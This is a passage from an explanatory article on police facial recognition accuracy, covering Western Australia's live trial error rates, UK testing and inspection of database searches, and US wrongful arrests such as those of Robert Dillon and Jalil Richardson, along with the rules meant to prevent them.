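| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. Almost nobody who walked past was on the watchlist, so the share of scans that produced a false alert is close to the false positive identification rate (FPIR), and a passer-by can use it to see how unlikely a false alert is. An officer who has just received an alert needs the other percentage, the chance that the alert is wrong.

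As in any search, the chance that an alert is wrong also depends on how many of the people scanned are on the list. If a tenth as many had been on it, there would have been about 28 correct alerts instead of 283 and still nine wrong ones, so nearly a quarter of the alerts would have been wrong.

Crowds differed during the trial. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about a third of the usual rate, according to figures in Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). If false alerts were as common there as elsewhere, one or two of the 15 would have been wrong, or about 10%. The published figures don't give the actual number of false alerts at the show.

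Commissioner Col Blanch confirmed the nine wrong alerts and said that none led to an arrest. Officers asked each person questions. This is the best case for human review, because the officers had much better evidence than the camera provided, but the mistakes still led police to stop nine people.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia objects to dividing the errors by all scans, and argues that the true error rate will be known only after the 122 people arrested have been to court. His first point is fair, but convictions don't measure whether the system identified people correctly, since a court can acquit someone it correctly identified. A more serious problem is that the police figures don't count people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. The police also decided which alerts were wrong, and nobody has published an independent check.

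### The algorithm on the police database

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million searchable custody photographs, and police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The German company Cognitec supplies the software. As is usual in investigative searches, each search returns a list of candidates, but a threshold limits who can appear on it. A trained operator examines the list and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to review it again and look for other evidence.

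In December 2025 the government published the results of the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec algorithm. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 images. The gallery had roughly 30,000 images for each sex in each of three ethnic groups, so unequal numbers cannot explain the differences between groups.

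With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for enrolled people. The table shows the results with a threshold. The second column is the share of enrolled people found, and the others are the FPIR for all unenrolled probes and for four of the groups.

| Threshold | Enrolled people found | FPIR, all | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
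| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At the 0.80 setting, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 5.3% for Asian men and 3.0% for Asian women. The strictest setting removed every false candidate but made miss rates unequal across groups. At that setting, the system found 99.0% of enrolled Asian men but only 83.0% of enrolled Black men.

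The Home Office doesn't give the threshold that police use, but says that searches find the right person over 99% of the time when that person is enrolled. In the table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who isn't enrolled returns somebody else. The Home Office says the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

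False candidates are usually from the same demographic group as the person in the probe, so the extra risk falls on enrolled people in that group. Each group's share of false candidates also depends on whom police search for. NPL calculated that if probes followed the demographic mix of arrests, white men would make up the largest share of false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70, even though each search for a white man is less likely to produce one.

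Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that after the laboratory's findings, police raised the threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold again later that month after users complained. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

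NPL's figures probably understate how often searches go wrong in real cases, because its pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. NPL notes that the right threshold may change with image quality. It also left comparisons between a pair of identical twins out of the false positive rates. The twins' pictures scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person, though the search never confused the twins when both were enrolled.

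### What the UK inspectorate found

In November 2026, HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a review of retrospective face recognition searches. In its announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS called the technology a valuable tool when police use it properly, but found that training and safeguards varied between forces.

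The inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that facial recognition results were "intelligence rather than evidence", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Less experienced investigators understood its limits least well, and according to Biometric Update they were also more likely to ask for a search.

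A face recognition match does not count as legal evidence of identification, but about a third of the 779 database users in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users responded, so the survey may not represent the rest.

Officers also submitted blurred pictures and frames that contained several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which cites the Guardian's coverage. When a picture contains several faces, a high score can reflect a correct match to the wrong face. In NPL's test, a small face in the background sometimes caused a false recognition, and the testers had to mark the intended person's eyes by hand and search again.

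National rules require forces to audit 1% of their search records, and these audits could reveal such mistakes. Only two forces had audited the correct number. Ten had audited more, seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 had sent incomplete figures or none. The inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Without better records, forces also cannot measure how often their reviewers accept a wrong candidate, which they would need to know to decide which cases to defer.

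### Robert Dillon

Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The fullest account is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed on 13 July. It presents only his side's allegations, but it quotes police notes and the warrant application.

The incident happened on 2 November 2023. An officer visited the restaurant the next day and took two photographs with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe that he photographed a computer screen playing the security footage, and that police later searched with these photographs instead of an export of the video. The lawyers describe the man's face as low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

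On 15 December, Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed the result of a face search to Scott O'Connell, the Jacksonville Beach officer in charge of the case. In his notes, O'Connell called it "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers allege that Walters didn't tell him how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored, or that the picture was poor.

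O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January, the restaurant manager picked Dillon's photograph from a set of six and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had told police that the suspect was a regular customer, but Dillon's address was 300 miles away. A search of licence plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.

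According to the ACLU, O'Connell left all of this out of his warrant application except the manager's identification. The application also included the 93% match and pointed out that the manager had chosen the same man as the software. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charge that October, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification*.

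The State Attorney's Office told reporters that face recognition had helped identify the wrong person as a suspect, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. The claims that O'Connell deliberately withheld evidence and that Walters searched with photographs of a screen are still allegations. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office declined to comment because of the lawsuit. Jacksonville Beach did the same, according to Orlando Weekly's *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*.

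Which system produced the match is also less certain than early reports suggested. The original June lawsuit named FACES, a database run by the sheriff of Pinellas County, and made the sheriff a defendant. The July version refers only to "an FRT database" and no longer names him. His office had replied that results are never "matches", that officers must investigate independently, and that failing to do so is "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

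### Jalil Richardson

Jalil Richardson's case involved the same sheriff's office. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville reported that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. According to a police report cited in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his*, investigators used face recognition to compare footage from the car park with a picture of Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. The seller had shown a fake identity card, and accounts differ on whether police searched with the footage, the card or both.

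Richardson's wife says an officer told her that the software had returned her husband as an "85% match". The State Attorney's Office later used the same figure and said that the match and two eyewitness identifications had been enough for probable cause. Police arrested Richardson in North Carolina, and he spent 33 days in jail there and then 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina when the car was sold.

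The sheriff's office denies that software decided the arrest. In a statement printed in Action News Jax's *JSO*, it says that the buyer and his brother each picked Richardson from a photo lineup, and that the buyer identified him again in court. Both witnesses had spent about half an hour with the seller. Two judges found probable cause, one after a hearing with Richardson's lawyer present.

In another statement, the office called the similarity score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". This wording makes it easy to mistake the score for the probability that two pictures show the same person. The office had not told Action News Jax what score it requires before pursuing a lead.

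### Why the witnesses agreed with the software

The software had chosen Richardson because he looked like the man the witnesses had met, so they are weaker and less independent evidence against him than they seem. The ACLU makes the same argument about Dillon's lineup. Police fill a lineup with people who resemble the suspect, but if the suspect is a lookalike whom the software found, he will usually resemble the culprit more than they do.

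A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a lineup 60% of the time, and an innocent man who became a suspect for some unrelated reason 10% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If software found the innocent man by searching millions of faces, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, so a pick would multiply the odds by only 1.2. Picks by two such witnesses, even if they judge separately, would multiply the odds by 1.44 instead of 36.

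The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face recognition results, including those of Dillon and Richardson. In more than half, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. The true number is probably higher, because cases take a long time to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, arrested in June 2021, but the press did not report it until April 2026.

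The count also predates another Jacksonville case, which Kate Payne uncovered in September. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) does not name the victim, a 38-year-old man. According to Biometric Update, a sex offender had taken two pictures from the man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer. Police ran the pictures through face recognition software, got the man's name and arrested him. The software had apparently identified him correctly. No measure of confidence in the match could have prevented the arrest, because the police's mistake was to assume that the man in the pictures had sent them.

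### What the rules require

Written policies tell officers not to rely on a match alone. Jacksonville Beach's policy calls results "strictly investigative leads", but the ACLU says the policy doesn't explain how to judge a picture's quality or what other evidence an officer needs before seeking a warrant. An officer could believe that a lineup satisfies the policy.

The 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest bars Detroit police from arresting someone based only on a face search followed by a lineup. It also requires them to have independent evidence before they hold the lineup. Indiana also bars arrests based only on a search and a lineup. On the evidence made public so far, such a rule would probably have prevented the arrests of Dillon and Richardson. At least twenty US jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Vermont, have banned police use of face recognition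 altogether.

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, nobody may act on an identification from a remote biometric system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover one-to-one verification, such as unlocking a phone. EU or national lawmakers can also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, so the rule may not apply to the searches most likely to lead to an arrest. An amendment has postponed the start date to 2 December 2027.

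It matters that the reviewers work separately. Suppose each accepts 80% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree lowers those figures to 64% and 1%. If the second reviewer always follows the first, they stay at 80% and 10%. Two officers also handled Dillon's case, but the second had already heard that the result was a 93% match.

The UK has no comprehensive law on police face recognition. The government has consulted on one, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch expects it to form part of a Police Reform Bill. The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, including that the Home Office should consider new legislation and a statutory code of practice by June 2027, and that the government should set up independent oversight by the end of 2027.

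None of these rules requires software to report a measured uncertainty for each identification beyond the score, and none of the police systems described here is known to use one. The closest substitute is image quality. After auditing five police forces, the UK's data protection regulator recommended that forces set and use image quality standards, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The recommendation does not specify what should happen to an image that fails them.

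Police can ignore a warning that a match is uncertain. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives searched the face recognition system FACES with a poor photograph in a case about $50 worth of crack cocaine. According to the ACLU, the system gave Willie Allen Lynch a low confidence score, but an analyst still sent his picture and criminal record to officers as the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false, and the courts denied him the information about the system that he wanted to challenge it.
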